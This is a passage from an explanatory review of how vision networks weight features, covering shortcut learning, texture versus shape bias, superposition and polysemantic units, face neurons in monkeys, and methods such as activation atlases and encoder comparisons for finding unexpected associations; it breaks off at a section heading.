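In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested whether faint patterns help networks that learn in ways other than training on labels. They made two versions of the photograph collection Tiny-ImageNet, one with mainly the faint patterns and one with mainly the robust properties. They trained networks on each version and tested how well a simple classifier could use the resulting representations. With ordinary training on labels, the faint patterns gave 64.5% of the accuracy from the full photographs, and the robust properties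 gave 88.0%. In diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from pictures, the faint patterns gave only 14.1%, and the robust properties gave 86.1%.

Li and colleagues conclude that the faint patterns are shortcuts specific to one kind of training. This fits the idea that a network gives a property weight according to how much it affects the correct answer, because the correct answer for a network that removes noise is different from the correct answer for a classifier. But Li and colleagues took their faint patterns from a classifier trained on labels, so the result doesn't show whether diffusion models have invisible patterns of their own.

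## Why do easy surface properties count for so much?

If a property gains weight by influencing a network's answer, its weight depends on whether the network comes to use it when other properties would also work. For example, if most of the water birds in a set of training photographs are on water, a network could get most of the labels right from either the bird or the background. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) uses two quantities to explain which property a network relies on. Predictivity is how reliably a property indicates the right answer in the training data, and availability is how easily a network can extract the property from the input. In the paper's experiments, networks often relied on the more available property even when it was less predictive.

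### A weaker clue that is easier to read

Each training example in these experiments started as two hidden numbers, z_c for the "core" property and z_s for the "shortcut". Both tended to be positive in one class and negative in the other. The sign of the core number matched the class 90% of the time, and that of the shortcut matched it less often, for example 85% of the time. The researchers then mixed the two into an input of 100 numbers:

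x = α_c z_c w_c + α_s z_s w_s

Here w_c and w_s are random vectors of length one, and α_c and α_s scale the core property and the shortcut. Raising α_s makes the shortcut more prominent but no more reliable. The researchers amplified the shortcut up to 64 times as much as the core property.

Amplification would make no difference to an ideal classifier, which could divide it out. When the core property has a predictivity of 0.9 and the shortcut 0.85, and the two are correlated as strongly as the researchers chose, the ideal classifier gives the core property about 2.5 times the weight of the shortcut. Some use of the shortcut is therefore correct, and the measure of bias has to allow for it.

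To measure the bias, the researchers tested each network on 900 combinations of the two hidden numbers, spread evenly over a grid. If ŷ is the network's answer, +1 or −1, then

reliance = |average of ŷ × sign(z_s)| − |average of ŷ × sign(z_c)|

shortcut bias = reliance of the network − reliance of the ideal classifier

Reliance is 1 for a classifier that uses only the shortcut and −1 for one that uses only the core property.

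When the two properties were equally predictive, the networks relied more on the amplified one. With enough amplification, they relied more on this shortcut property even when it was less predictive. One example network had a shortcut bias of 0.53. Deeper networks had a larger bias. Linear networks had very little bias, but a single nonlinear hidden layer was enough to produce it.

Enlarging a shape in a picture has the same effect as amplification. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues drew a circle and a square in each picture, with colours that encoded the two hidden numbers, and trained ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, to classify the pictures. The larger they made the circle, the more the network relied on it. When the circle was the shortcut and was four times as available as the square, the network was biased towards the circle even when it was less predictive than the square.

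Backgrounds may count for so much partly because they usually cover more of a photograph than the objects in front of them. Researchers tested this on Waterbirds, a set of pictures that combine birds with land or water backgrounds. The kind of bird indicated the right label 99% of the time. But as the background became more predictive, ResNet-18 made many more mistakes on birds with mismatched backgrounds than an ideal classifier would. It made fewer when the researchers enlarged the birds, removed patches of background or took out the background's colour, even though none of these changes made the background less reliable as a clue.

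### Why the cut-off matters

Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for the difference between networks with and without cut-offs. A very wide network with one inner layer learns almost like a kernel machine. Without a cut-off between the layers, its measure of closeness between two examples, called the kernel, is their dot product. With a cut-off that replaces negative values with zero, the kernel also depends on the angle between the examples in a more complicated way.

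The kernel and the data together determine a few basic patterns, and the network's prediction is a mixture of them. Without a cut-off there is only one pattern, which measures how far an input lies along the line between the averages of the two classes. In the researchers' analysis, rescaling a property changes how strongly this pattern contributes but can't change the mixture. With a cut-off there are two patterns, so rescaling can change their proportions.

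The researchers then compared how sensitive the prediction is to rescaling each property. Without a cut-off, the two sensitivities are always equal. With one, the difference between them has the same sign as

a₁²μ₁² − a₂²μ₂²

where a₁ and a₂ are the amplifications, and μ₁ and μ₂ are the distances of the class averages from zero before amplification, which are larger for more predictive properties. The prediction is therefore more sensitive to the property with the larger product of a and μ. For predictivities of 0.85 and 0.9, μ is about 1.04 and 1.28, so amplifying the weaker clue by a little over 1.23 is enough to tip the balance.

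The researchers derive this result for an extremely wide network, replace its kernel with a simpler approximation, and assume that the examples in each class hardly vary. The last assumption is the most problematic, because it makes both properties almost perfectly reliable, while in the experiments at least a tenth of the examples were misleading. The difference in sensitivity also appears only in the ninth derivative, so the formula gives the direction of the bias, but only the experiments provide evidence that the bias is large.

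### Easy properties take up more of the representation

In all these cases, a network could use either of two properties to predict one label. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) tested whether a network that needs both properties gives them equal weight. They trained networks to predict an easy property and a hard one through separate outputs. Each input was a list of 32 zeros and ones. The easy property was the value of one of these numbers, and the hard one was whether the sum of four others was odd. The two properties were independent, and the networks learned to predict both perfectly, even for new inputs.

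The researchers then measured how much of the variance in the last inner layer each property explained. The easy property explained far more than the hard one, and its share kept growing long after the network had mastered it, especially while the network was learning the hard one.

Learning order accounts for part of this gap. When Lampinen and colleagues trained a network on the hard property first, the gap narrowed, but the easy property still explained more. Another part arises because a network can compute a hard property in several ways. For two inputs, "exactly one is on" can be computed as "at least one, but not both", or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first". The network may represent these intermediate steps more strongly than the final result. When the researchers trained the hard property first and also counted every combination of the four relevant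 inputs, the gap disappeared.

These shares of the variance carry over directly to distances. The average squared distance between two randomly chosen items is twice the total variance of the representation, so a property that explains 60% of the variance also accounts for 60% of the average squared distance. Suppose the total variance is 1, the easy property explains 0.6 of it and the hard one 0.1. If each property is true of half the items, a difference in it adds four times its explained variance to the squared distance:

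| Items differ in | Added squared distance |
|---|---|
| The easy property only | 2.4 |
| The hard property only | 0.4 |
| Both | 2.8 |

Two items that share the easy property are therefore close together in the representation even if they differ in the hard one, but the network never confuses them in its answers.

The difference in weight also affects what later networks learn. Lampinen and colleagues trained new classifiers on these representations, using a label that both properties predicted equally well. When the properties were highly predictive, the classifiers relied mainly on the easy one.

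Other factors besides ease affect how much variance a property explains. Properties that were true of only 10% of the training inputs explained less variance than equally difficult properties that were true of half. In language-like tasks, properties with many possible values tended to explain more variance near the output than properties with two.

A property learned slowly can still end up explaining the most variance. In pictures of single objects, colour explained the most variance in ordinary CNNs, but shape did in ResNets, which have extra connections that add a layer's input to its output. Both kinds of network learned colour fastest and shape slowest. When the pictures contained three objects and the networks also had to compare two of them, colour and texture explained more variance than shape in both kinds. The order in which a network learns properties therefore helps predict how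 much variance each will explain after training, but not reliably.

### When broad distinctions come first

Early learning doesn't always favour surface properties. Children usually learn broad distinctions, such as animals versus plants, before finer ones. *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018) showed that simple linear networks with one hidden layer do the same. The input identifies an item, such as a canary, and the network learns to list the item's properties.

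Suppose the items are a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. All four grow, the two animals move, the two plants have roots, and each item has one property of its own, such as flying or having bark. Singular value decomposition splits this table of items and properties into independent patterns and gives each a strength s. The pattern common to all four items has strength √7, or about 2.65. The distinction between animals and plants has strength √3, or about 1.73, and the distinctions between canary and salmon and between oak and rose each have strength 1. Broader patterns are stronger because they account for more of the table.

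If training starts from very small parameters, the time it takes to learn a distinction is approximately

t = (τ/s) × ln(s/ε)

where τ depends on the speed of training and ε is the small starting strength. The logarithm changes slowly, so the time is roughly proportional to 1/s. A network without an inner layer takes τ × ln(s/ε) instead, and learns all the distinctions at about the same time.

In the representation, each distinction stretches the items apart in proportion to how much of it the network has learned. The example gives these squared distances, apart from a common factor:

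| Stage of training | Canary and salmon | Canary and oak |
|---|---|---|
| After learning animals versus plants | 0 | 1.73 |
| After learning all the distinctions | 2 | 2.73 |

Halfway through training, the network represents the canary and the salmon identically, and it gives "a salmon can fly" a score of 0.5. The score falls to zero only when the network learns to separate birds from fish. Saxe and colleagues compare such temporary errors to young children's belief that worms have bones.

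This human-like order depends on two conditions. The network must learn to predict many properties that correlate with broad categories, and the inputs themselves must have little similarity to one another. Saxe and colleagues assume the second condition to make the mathematics manageable.

An ordinary image classifier learns from photographs, and two photographs with grass in them are similar before any training. The usual labels also treat every wrong answer as equally wrong, so they don't show that two breeds of dog have more in common than a dog and a truck. The strongest early distinction is then likely to be a difference in appearance that happens to separate many labels, such as background colour. Early learning should favour the human order when the labels group things by kind, and surface properties when the grouping comes mostly from the inputs.

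### Architecture or training data?

Researchers still disagree about why image classifiers often rely on texture. In a 2026 ICML position paper, Kayyam attributes this reliance to the design of convolutional neural networks, including their small filters and their use of pooling, which merges neighbouring responses and so discards the exact positions that define a shape.

Kayyam trained several kinds of network on small pictures in which every square was striped and every circle dotted, so shape and texture were equally predictive. When tested on dotted squares and striped circles, the networks classified them by texture. They were also consistently more accurate with texture alone than with shape alone.

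This shows that networks can rely on texture even when shape would work just as well, but it is weak evidence that convolution is the cause. A fully connected network, which has no local filters, was also more accurate with texture than with shape. The texture filled the whole object, which may have made it more available. Kayyam also tested a CNN with sparser activity and found that it relied more on shape in these pictures, but not in textured pictures of digits and clothes.

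The opposing view is that the training data is the main cause. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 on pictures in which shape and texture conflicted. In one set, each picture showed a large letter made of small copies of a different letter. Both networks learned to name the large letter at least as accurately as the small one, so their architecture doesn't prevent them from learning to classify by overall shape.

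They suspected that a common training step was part of the problem. Each time a photograph is used, the standard procedure cuts out a random piece, which may cover as little as 8% of the picture, and enlarges it. A piece of a cat usually contains fur but often not the cat's whole outline, so cropping makes shape a less reliable clue. Cropping from the centre instead increased shape preference in all four CNNs they tested, including ResNet-50, where it rose from 19.5% to 28.4%.

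They then added other changes to the training photographs, one after another, starting from random crops:

| Training of ResNet-50 | Shape preference | Accuracy on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 19.5% | 76.6% |
| Colour distortion added | 25.8% | 76.9% |
| Blur added | 30.7% | 76.8% |
| Noise added | 36.1% | 75.9% |
| Crops of at least 64% of the picture | 48.7% | 73.5% |
| More frequent changes | 55.2% | 72.0% |
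| Longer training | 62.2% | 71.1% |

The network also gave the right shape label for more of the conflicting pictures (38.3%, up from 11.7%), so the improvement did not come only from making texture harder to use. But its accuracy on ordinary photographs fell by 5.5 percentage points, as we would expect if texture is a useful clue in them.

The training objective had a smaller effect. A ResNet-50 trained to predict how each picture was rotated had a shape preference of 32.3%, compared with 21.9% for one trained on labels. SimCLR, which trains a network to give similar representations to altered versions of the same photograph, reached 37.0%. Training on labels with the same alterations reached 40.4%, so the alterations seem to matter more than the objective. Replacing convolution with a local form of attention, which combines nearby parts of a picture according to their content, made little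 difference.

Networks that favoured texture also represented shape. When a picture's shape and texture conflicted, a simple classifier could identify the shape from AlexNet's last convolutional layer with 77.9% accuracy, and the texture with 65.6%. Its accuracy on shape fell in later layers. This fits Lampinen and colleagues' finding that a network can represent a property and still give it little weight.

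In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert and colleagues also criticize the original test with elephant skin and similar textures, because the texture covered the background too. They argue that this made texture more available, whatever the network's usual preference. An experiment by Tartaglini and colleagues, which Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues describe, supports them. Networks classified more often by shape as the background texture became fainter.

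Burgert and colleagues also compared two ResNet-50 networks with the same architecture but different training. When they cut pictures into a six-by-six grid and shuffled the pieces, the network with basic training kept 28% of its normal accuracy, the one with modern training kept 62%, and people kept 76%. Such a large difference between the two networks must come from training, though some of the image alterations used in modern training resemble the test. But EfficientNet, another CNN with modern training, kept only 24%, so architecture may still matter.

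The largest shift so far comes from changing the order of the training data. In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) imitated the development of human sight from birth to the age of 25. They trained networks first on blurred pictures with weak colours and only the strongest contrasts, then on gradually clearer ones. One version raised ResNet-50's shape preference from 34% to 90%, close to the adult human figure of about 96%. A milder version raised it to 70% and improved accuracy from 63.0% to 65.0%.

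In these experiments, blur alone had little effect, raising shape preference only to 41%, whereas the gradual change in contrast alone raised it to 73%. Showing the same kinds of picture in random order worked less well than showing them in the natural order. The training also increased shape preference in eight other architectures, including vision transformers. *Learning to See Through a Baby's Eyes* (Cai, Lin and colleagues, 2026) also reports benefits from training that follows the stages of early infant vision.

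These results count against Kayyam's claim that more data or altered data can't remove the preference for texture. His claim about global shape is harder to dismiss. *Position: Evidence and Implications of Texture Bias in Deep Neural Networks*, the published version of his argument, attributes most apparent evidence of shape preference to local fragments of shape. Lu and colleagues did find some improvement on a test that hides shapes in the layout of whole scenes, where the usual fragments help little. Their best network named the hidden shape in only 36% of the pictures, though this was well above the 9% for an ordinary ResNet-50.

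Tests with object anagrams suggest that architecture limits which arrangements of parts a network can detect, while training strongly influences how much weight the network gives them. In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, networks that could combine information only within small patches scored near chance. High-scoring networks did much worse when the researchers stopped them from combining information across distant parts of the picture. Training mattered too, since networks trained only on labels scored lower than some equally accurate networks with other training objectives.

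### When texture is the right clue

Texture does not always seem to be the easiest property for networks to use, even in tasks that depend on it. In *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning*, Şirin, Hou and colleagues (2026) studied several such tasks, including classifying tissue samples, fabrics and types of ground. They split each picture into components, from coarse ones, such as gradual shading across the whole picture, to fine ones, such as the weave of a cloth. Networks relied mostly on a few coarse components, although the finer ones were more predictive.

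Şirin and colleagues then removed the coarsest components from both the training and the test pictures. Accuracy improved by up to 10%, even on test pictures of the same kind as the training pictures. It improved by up to 40% on pictures with added fog, which mainly alters coarse components. On CIFAR-10, a set of pictures of ordinary objects, it improved by only 0.6%. The coarse patterns were therefore poor clues even for the task the networks were trained on, and the networks had learned them at the expense of better ones.

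The effect appeared in CNNs and vision transformers, and sometimes in large pretrained models. The effect also shows that what is easy for a network depends on the pictures. The easy property may be the fur in a photograph of a cat, but the lighting in a close-up of cloth.

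## Do two things that excite the same unit share a property?

InceptionV1, an image classifier trained on ImageNet, has a unit that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Perhaps cats and cars share a visual property that people overlook, as the glass shark and the warplane shared edges. Or the network may use one unit for two unrelated features because it has too few units to give each feature its own. A feature here is a property that the network represents along its own direction.

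### Cats, foxes and cars

*Feature Visualization* (2017) described this unit by generating pictures that excite it. A program starts from random noise and changes the picture step by step so that the unit responds more strongly. Everything in the resulting picture is there because it raised the response, whereas a photograph also contains things that make no difference. One picture usually shows only one kind of thing that excites a unit, so the researchers generated several at once and penalised similarity between them. The pictures for this unit showed cats, foxes and cars.

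The same method can reveal a shared property. Another unit seemed at first to detect the tops of dogs' heads, because its generated picture contained eyes and downward curves. More varied pictures lacked the eyes, and one had upward curves, but they all had a texture like fur. The photographs that excited this unit included one of a spoon with a texture and colour similar to dog fur.

In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) argued that a unit excited by both cats and cars was not responding to a property the two share. Pictures generated to excite the unit contained a cat's eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, which they took as evidence against "some subtle shared feature".

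AISafety.info, a website with introductory articles, describes a simpler test. If the unit detected sleekness, snakes and ferrets should excite it too. The site reports that such units responded only to cats and cars in experiments of this kind, but it doesn't name any. The test also rules out only the property that someone thought to try. A person who had never studied thermodynamics might see a unit respond to both heating and the mixing of two gases and call it polysemantic, when it tracked entropy.

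Generated pictures are better evidence because nobody has to guess the property in advance. But the penalty for resemblance can add irrelevant details, such as eyes, so researchers also check the pictures against photographs.

InceptionV1 provides further evidence that two things can excite the same unit without sharing a property. In one layer, a single unit detects cars by responding to windows above wheels. In the next layer, the network spreads this car feature over several units that mainly detect dogs. The network had therefore already separated cars from dogs before mixing them, which would be odd if they shared a property that kept it from telling them apart.

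In *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions*, Gupta and Kumar (2025) tried to measure how common such units are. For each unit in two late stages of a ResNet-50, they collected the 50 image patches that excited it most and scored how well these patches split into separate groups that a person could name. Units in the last stage scored higher than those in the stage before. When they pasted a patch from one of a unit's groups into another picture, the unit's response rose more than it did with control patches.

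However, this index doesn't distinguish a shared property from shared storage. A unit that detected roundness might respond to oranges, clocks and wheels, which also form separate groups with different names. One of the index's three checks against chance also looks faulty, because it compares the grouping of the patches with their grouping after a random rotation, and rotation doesn't change the distances between them.

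### Five features in two dimensions

A layer with n units has only n directions at right angles to each other, but the number of directions that are *almost* at right angles grows exponentially with n. A network can therefore represent more features than it has units by storing them along overlapping directions, if it can tolerate some overlap. Olah and colleagues call this superposition.

Suppose a network represents five features, A to E, with only two units. It can space their directions evenly around a circle, so that neighbours are 72 degrees apart and non-neighbours are 144 degrees apart. We read off a feature by taking the dot product of the representation with that feature's direction. If only A is present, the reading for A is 1. The readings for its neighbours, B and E, are cos 72°, or about 0.31, even though both are absent. The readings for C and D are cos 144°, or about −0.81.

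The network can remove these false readings by subtracting 0.31 from every reading and replacing negative results with zero. This leaves 0.69 for A, which the network can scale back up to 1 by multiplying by about 1.45. The correction works perfectly for one feature at a time, but it can fail badly for two:

| Features present | Reading for A | Reading for B | Reading for C | Reading for D | Reading for E |
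|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A and B | 1.45 | 1.45 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A and C | 0 | 0.45 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When A and C occur together, the network registers neither of them and instead registers B, which is absent. How much this matters depends on how often features occur together. If each feature is independently present in half of the inputs, two or more occur together in 81% of inputs. This falls to 8% if each is present in a tenth of the inputs, and to 0.1% if each is present in a hundredth.

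Small trained networks make a similar trade-off. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) describes a network trained to represent five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When the features were usually present, the network represented the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each was absent 80% of the time, it represented four features in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it arranged all five as a pentagon, as in the example.

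This would let one unit represent cats and cars with little confusion. Few photographs show both, so later layers can usually use the other units to determine which is present.

### Polysemantic units without superposition

In the pentagon, both units are polysemantic. If A points along the first unit, the second unit's value is 0.95 for B and 0.59 for C. But a unit can respond to two unrelated features even when the network has enough dimensions to represent both separately. Suppose a layer with two units represents one feature as (0.71, 0.71) and another as (−0.71, 0.71). The second unit responds equally to both, but their directions are at right angles, so neither feature affects the reading of the other.

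Here, rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives each feature its own axis. No rotation can do this for five features in two dimensions, which is why sparse autoencoders are designed to find more features than a layer has units. The proposed entanglement between owls and "087" also relied on there being more features than dimensions.

Lack of room is only one possible reason for shared storage, so a polysemantic unit alone doesn't show that a network has run out of space. Gupta and Kumar cite work in which noise or certain penalties during training produced polysemantic units for reasons unrelated to capacity. According to AISafety.info, the random values from which training starts can also produce them.

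### Features that occur together

If a network stores unrelated features together only to save room, it shouldn't matter much which ones it pairs. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) trained ten networks on each of three patterns of input correlation to represent six classes in two dimensions, then compared the angles between the classes across networks. The average correlation between the networks' arrangements was 0.18 when the inputs were uncorrelated, 0.47 when they were correlated in pairs, and 0.92 when the correlations were global. So chance largely determines which features end up next to an unrelated one, while the data can almost completely determine how correlated features are arranged.

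Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, examined what happens with the correlations in real text. They recorded which of 10,000 common words appeared in each of about 1.6 million training passages from Wikipedia. A small network had to compress each record into far fewer numbers and then reconstruct it. If fⱼ is 1 when word j is present and 0 otherwise, and wⱼ is that word's direction, then the reading for word i is

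‖wᵢ‖² fᵢ + (the sum of (wᵢ · wⱼ) fⱼ over all other words j) + bᵢ

where bᵢ is a constant, and the network replaces negative readings with zero. The middle term is the interference from other words. In the pentagon this was only an error to remove, but for words that often occur together it is useful evidence.

"December" raises the reading for "Christmas", which is more likely to appear in a passage that mentions December. If a passage mentions every month, the months' contributions nearly cancel out, so a list of months does not produce a false reading for "Christmas". The network could hardly reconstruct "Beatles" when it was the only word present. In 81% of the test passages that contained "Beatles", the other words improved its reconstruction.

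The twelve months formed a circle, with each month near those it most often occurred with. Groups of related words were clearest when the network had little room or when training pulled its parameters towards zero. With more room, the months were closer to right angles to one another. The same network can also use both kinds of storage. In one with 800 units, the 522 most frequent words were fairly easy to recover without the cut-off, while 4,073 others needed it.

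"December" and "Christmas" therefore overlap because they occur together, as coffee and cups do, rather than because they are alike. This is a third explanation for a link within a network, although Prieto and colleagues tested it on records that ignore word order and grammar. They also found that a network trained to give the compass direction from one US city to another arranged the cities as on a map. This order did not come from co-occurrence, since the data contained no correlations between the cities. Two cities that are close together in that network do share a property, which is their location.

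The angle between two features doesn't show how much they disturb each other in practice. Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, propose a measure that also takes account of how the network uses them:

effective interference = overlap × how often both are active × average product of their strengths when both are active

The overlap is the dot product of the two directions, each of length one. If the strengths are always 1, an overlap of 0.31 between features that coincide in 1% of inputs gives 0.0031. An overlap of 0.05 between features that coincide in half of inputs gives 0.025, about eight times as much. If cats and cars never appear together, this measure is zero for them even if their overlap is large.

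### Faces, clocks and fruit

The best evidence for shared properties comes from monkey brains. The inferior temporal cortex, an area involved in recognising objects, contains "face neurons", which respond more strongly to faces than to other things. They also respond somewhat to clocks and round fruit. In *Face neurons encode nonsemantic features*, Bardon, Xiao and colleagues (2022) looked for non-face pictures that would excite these neurons as strongly as faces do.

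They used a program that generated pictures, measured a neuron's response to each, and evolved new pictures from the results. One neuron fired about 26 times a second above its resting rate for human faces, and about 64 times for the pictures evolved for it. The researchers then asked people whether each picture contained a face, and how face-like it was on a scale from 1 to 5:

| Pictures | Said there was a face | Average rating |
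|---|---|---|
| Photographs of faces | 94% | 4.9 |
| The same kind of photographs, redrawn by the image generator | 84% | 3.1 |
| Evolved for face neurons | 19% | 1.6 |
| Evolved for neurons that did not prefer faces | 11% | 1.4 |
| Photographs of other things | 5% | 1.2 |

The second row shows that the generator could produce recognisable faces, so its style can't explain the low scores of the evolved pictures. Bardon and colleagues conclude that face neurons detect visual properties that are common in faces, not faces as such. Among ordinary photographs, the neurons generally responded more to those that people rated as more face-like. However, the neurons were in monkeys and the judges were people, so the evolved pictures might look more like faces to a monkey than to a person.

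*Face cells encode object parts more than facial configuration of illusory faces* supports this conclusion with evidence from objects in which people see a face. The face cells' preference for these objects depended mainly on the objects' parts rather than their face-like arrangement.

A stricter test is whether responses to one category can predict responses to another. *Parallel Backpropagation for Shared-Feature Visualization* (Lappe, Bognár and colleagues, 2024) describes a study in which Vinken and colleagues fitted a model only to face neurons' responses to pictures without faces. The model predicted the same neurons' responses to faces. Roundness and other simple shape properties explained only a small part of the responses, so a clock's roundness is at best part of the reason it excites face neurons.

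### Finding the shared part

Lappe and colleagues then did the reverse with neurons that prefer bodies. They recorded from two areas of macaque cortex and fitted a model for each recording channel, using only pictures of a computer-generated monkey in various poses. Each picture went through a ResNet-50, and the model predicted the channel's response as the dot product of the resulting representation a and learned weights w.

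The models also predicted responses to objects, which they had not been fitted to. The correlation between predicted and recorded responses was significantly positive in 93.7% of the channels in one area and 95.3% in the other. The researchers had chosen some of the objects because the models predicted very high or very low responses to them, which makes a correlation easier to detect. Each channel recorded several neurons, so its responses to bodies and objects could partly come from different neurons. But if those neurons had unrelated preferences, a model fitted to bodies would not be expected to predict responses to objects.

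To find out what a particular object shares with a body, they developed a method called parallel backpropagation. It first multiplies each number in the two pictures' representations by its weight for the neuron, then uses cosine similarity to find the body picture most like the object. Each feature i contributes

βᵢ = (a_body,i × wᵢ) × (a_object,i × wᵢ) / (length of the weighted body vector × length of the weighted object vector)

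These contributions add up to the similarity. Suppose three features each have a weight of 1, and the body is represented as (3, 4, 0) and the object as (3, 0, 4). Both vectors have length 5, so the first feature contributes 9/25, or 0.36, and the others contribute nothing. The second feature is strong only in the body and the third only in the object, so neither can explain why the neuron responds to both.

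The method then works backwards through the network to find the pixels that most affect each feature and highlights them in both pictures in proportion to βᵢ. Long, thin parts of objects often matched arms or shoulders. Other parts matched tails, heads or torsos, and some compact objects matched a crouching monkey. The same object could excite one channel through a part that resembled a leg and another through a part that resembled a torso.

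Some objects that strongly excited a channel shared no visible feature with its preferred bodies. Lappe and colleagues suggest that the neurons may prefer something missing from the body pictures, or that the model failed to capture their preferences. These cases could also be a biological form of shared storage, but the experiment can't show this.

The meaning of a neuron's response may also change within a fraction of a second. Shi, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex*, showed monkeys 1,525 faces and 1,392 other objects. For each face neuron, they estimated which direction in AlexNet's representation raised its response, separately for faces and objects. From about 50 to 100 milliseconds after a picture appeared, the two directions were similar. The direction for faces then changed in less than 20 milliseconds, while the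 direction for objects stayed the same. In 62% of the neurons in one area, the direction for faces clearly reversed along the two main dimensions.

A shared property can explain why a clock excites a face neuron, but only the early part of the neuron's response to faces can be explained this way. The later part helps tell one face from another. A unit in an ordinary feed-forward classifier computes its response only once, so its response can't change over time like this.

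### What the two explanations predict

If dogs and a spoon excite a unit because of a fur-like texture, then a woollen hat with the same texture should excite it too, and removing the texture from the spoon should weaken the response. Responses don't carry over to new kinds of thing in this way when two things merely share storage, as in the cat-and-car unit. That unit should respond to new cats and new cars, but we can't predict from this how it will respond to a ferret or a boat.

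The explanations also differ in what should happen when researchers retrain the network from different random starting values. A link through texture should usually return, because the spoon still resembles fur and texture is still a useful clue. A link through storage should often change, so cars might share a unit with birds instead of cats. Adding units should also separate cats from cars more readily than the spoon from fur.

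A single unit can link things in both ways. The unit in InceptionV1 was excited by cats, foxes and cars. Cats and foxes both have fur, whiskers and pointed ears, so the unit could link them through these shared properties, but it could link cats with cars only because it represents both.

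## How are unexpected associations found and checked?

Someone has to notice that a unit links dogs with a spoon before a researcher can test whether texture explains the link. *Feature Visualization* found its examples by examining single units, but large networks have many thousands of units, and some associations involve the whole representation. Other methods search more widely for candidate associations. Researchers then have to check these, because an apparent link may come from an image's background or from the way they measured closeness.

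### Listing nearest neighbours

The simplest way to look for unexpected associations is to run a collection of images through a network, pick one image, and list the images whose vectors have the highest cosine similarity to its vector. Ferns among the ten nearest neighbours of a lizard would be a possible unexpected association.

*Same Space or Not* (2026) also used cosine similarity, and its results suggest that this measure can closely follow appearance. Each of its 1,000 questions has four views of a scene, one of which contradicts the others about the layout. The researchers took the view with the lowest average similarity to the other three as the network's answer. Four vision transformers and nine versions of CLIP, an OpenAI model that learned to match images with captions, were right 19% to 22% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. On "swap" questions, they were right at most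 10% of the time. A correct view from a new angle probably looks more different from the others than a contradictory view from a familiar angle does.

The main weakness of a neighbour list is that it doesn't show why two images are close, though parallel backpropagation can highlight the parts that match. The list can also only include images from the collection, so a fern can't appear among the neighbours if nobody included one.

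### Mapping a whole layer

In *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (2019), Carter, Armstrong and colleagues mapped what the layers of InceptionV1 respond to. They ran a million ImageNet photographs through the network and recorded the vector representing one random patch from each. They used a program called UMAP to arrange these vectors on a flat map, with similar ones near each other. Then they laid a grid over the map, averaged the vectors in each cell, and generated a picture for each cell that would produce roughly that average.

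They also estimated how much each cell supports each label. For a vector h, they multiplied each unit's value by the rate at which the label's score rises with that unit, and added up the results:

support = h₁ × (rate for unit 1) + h₂ × (rate for unit 2) + …

This let them compare two labels by looking for pictures that support one much more than the other. When they compared "grey whale" with "great white shark", one picture that favored the shark label resembled both a shark's white teeth and pink mouth and the red stitching on a baseball. It supported "baseball" more than any other label, which suggested that a baseball might make the network more likely to answer "great white shark". When the researchers pasted a small baseball into a photograph of a grey whale, the top label changed to "great white shark". With a larger baseball, it changed to "baseball".

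The researchers found a similar link between scuba divers and steam locomotives, apparently because air tanks, like locomotives, are round, shiny and metallic. A third comparison suggested that the network used noodles to tell woks from frying pans. The training photographs probably showed noodles more often in woks than in frying pans, so the network could link noodles with woks even though they don't look alike. According to OpenAI's *Introducing activation atlases*, adding noodles to the corner of a picture fooled the network 45% of the time, and some other additions worked up to 93% of the time.

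Carter and colleagues tested ten such additions on 1,000 photographs each. The label changed to the intended one for about two in five photographs, or about half when the researchers chose the best corner and size for each. They also tried patches of random noise, to check that the additions did more than cover up evidence for the original label.

The main weakness of an atlas is that a flat map can't preserve all the distances between vectors with hundreds of numbers. The layout depends on the mapping program's settings, and averaging over a badly chosen grid can hide an important feature. The atlas also shows only combinations of units that occur in the sampled photographs. A person still has to notice that a picture looks like two things at once, and many comparisons between labels show no such resemblance.

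### Comparing two encoders

An encoder is a network, or part of one, that turns an input into a representation. In *Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024), Tong and colleagues looked for pairs of images that the encoder CLIP represents as similar but DINOv2, an encoder trained on images without captions, does not. They kept pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.95 in CLIP but below 0.6 in DINOv2.

They then looked for the differences that CLIP had missed and wrote 300 simple questions about 150 pairs, such as whether a dog is facing left or right. People answered 95.7% of the questions correctly. The researchers sorted the differences into nine patterns with help from the language model GPT-4, including direction, number, position, viewpoint and written text. Captions seldom mention which way a dog is facing, which may be why CLIP gives this property little weight.

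LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP, two language models that used CLIP to process images, tended to fail on the same patterns as CLIP, with correlations above 0.7. Both models are now old, and later versions of CLIP separate such pairs better. *un²CLIP* (2025) reports an improvement from further training, and *Kernel-based Unsupervised Embedding Alignment for Enhanced Visual Representation in Vision-language Models* (2025) reports one from making CLIP's representations more like DINOv2's. The original search chose pairs that DINOv2 separates, which makes the second result less surprising. Scores for single patterns are unreliable because, as *Rethinking Contrastive Loss in CLIP Post-training* (2026) points out, each pattern has only 15 pairs in this test, so one pair changes the score by 6.67 percentage points.

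The method's main weakness is that it depends on the second encoder. If DINOv2 also places two images close together, the search misses them. A disagreement between the encoders also doesn't show which one is closer to human judgment. People can easily tell a photograph of a dog facing left from one of a dog facing right, but they may still consider the two very similar.

### Reading a feature's top images

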